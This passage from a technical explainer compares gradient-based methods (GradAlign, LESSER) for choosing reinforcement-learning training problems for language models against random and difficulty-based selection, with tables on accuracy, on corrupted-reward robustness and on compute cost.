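- **Unreliable rewards:** they replaced the rewards on half of the problems with coin flips.
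- **Few relevant problems:** the target was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, which made up only 12 per cent of the pool.
- **Low-quality data:** the pool came from a large collection of web problems, many of them too easy to teach much.

They compared it with choosing problems at random, with choosing problems whose success rate is nearest 50 per cent, and with LearnAlign, which compares gradients within the training pool and uses no validation set. The table gives average accuracy on held-out tests.

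| Setting | GradAlign | Random | Nearest 50% success | LearnAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable rewards | 44.4% | 37.2% | 15.2% | 39.1% |
| Few relevant problems | 34.0% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 28.2% |
| Low-quality data | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

The advantage over random choice is large in the first two settings, where the researchers made much of the pool useless for the target, but only 2.1 points on the web problems, which are closer to what a developer would find. The researchers gave every method the same number of training steps, not the same compute. Yang and colleagues argue that extra training would not have helped random choice, because its accuracy fell after step 120 in one of the web-data tests.

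### Coin flips look like ideal problems

In the first setting, selecting problems by difficulty can favour corrupted ones. A problem with coin-flip rewards appears to have a success rate of about 50 per cent, whatever the model writes, so a filter that targets 50 per cent selects it ahead of most real problems. In GradAlign's first round, corrupted problems made up 82 per cent of such a filter's selection and 18 per cent of GradAlign's.

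Gradients can distinguish corrupted problems from sound ones because random rewards favour no particular kind of answer. The policy gradient of a corrupted problem is zero on average, so a gradient measured from a few answers is noise and has no consistent relation to the validation gradient. The gradient of a sound problem is more likely to point in a useful direction.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this test with LESSER, their method that uses output-layer gradients and needs less compute. They corrupted half of 512 problems, sampled 64 answers to each from Qwen3-8B-Base, and had each method choose 128 of the problems.

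| Method | Corrupted problems chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 35 | 27.3% |
| Output-layer gradients (LESSER) | 38 | 29.7% |
| Random (expected) | 64 | 50% |
| Nearest 50% success | 111 | 86.7% |

Output-layer gradients selected only three more corrupted problems than full gradients. But even with full gradients, over a quarter of the selected problems were ones the model could learn nothing from. The corrupted share of GradAlign's selections also rose during training, from 18 to 30 per cent by step 100.

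Coin-flip rewards are close to the worst case for a difficulty filter that targets a 50 per cent pass rate. A wrong answer key usually gives consistent rewards. If the model mostly solves the problem correctly, nearly all its answers fail, and the filter would tend to drop the problem. The sail problem, with its answer of 12.8, would have looked hard rather than ideal. A faulty grader that accepts about half of all answers would do more harm than a wrong answer key.

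### Finding a few useful problems in a mixed pool

Zhang and colleagues also used LESSER during training. The target was Countdown, which again made up 12 per cent of the pool. In each of five rounds, LESSER scored 5,120 candidate problems using 16 answers to each and chose 256, on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained for 10 steps. In the first round, 69 per cent of LESSER's choices matched those of full-gradient GradAlign, a far larger overlap than between the two kinds of gradient in supervised training. Both methods reached the same final accuracy.

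LESSER took 15 training steps to match the accuracy that random choice reached after 50, a 70 per cent reduction. The reduction is smaller if we also count the answers sampled for scoring. LESSER used about 246,000 answers for training and another 170,000 for the two scoring rounds needed by then, which is about half the 819,000 that random choice used in 50 steps. Using only the output layer cut the time to score one round's answers from 63 to 18 minutes on one GPU, but the model still had to generate those answers.

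The results are averages of two runs on one small model, and the target was a single kind of puzzle, Countdown. Countdown problems are easy to recognize, so a developer who wanted to improve only that skill could select them by source, without computing gradients. Neither paper reports a comparison with this approach. GradAlign's tests used models with up to 8 billion weights.

Gradient selection also depends on having validation problems that represent the target. The set can be small, since GradAlign reached 32.7 per cent with 10 Countdown validation problems, compared with 34.0 per cent with 100. But Yang and colleagues warn that a mismatched set would favour the wrong training problems. Broader targets are harder to represent. When the validation set combined problems from SuperGPQA, which covers many graduate subjects, and TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems, GradAlign beat random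 selection by 4.1 points on TheoremQA but by only 0.2 on SuperGPQA.
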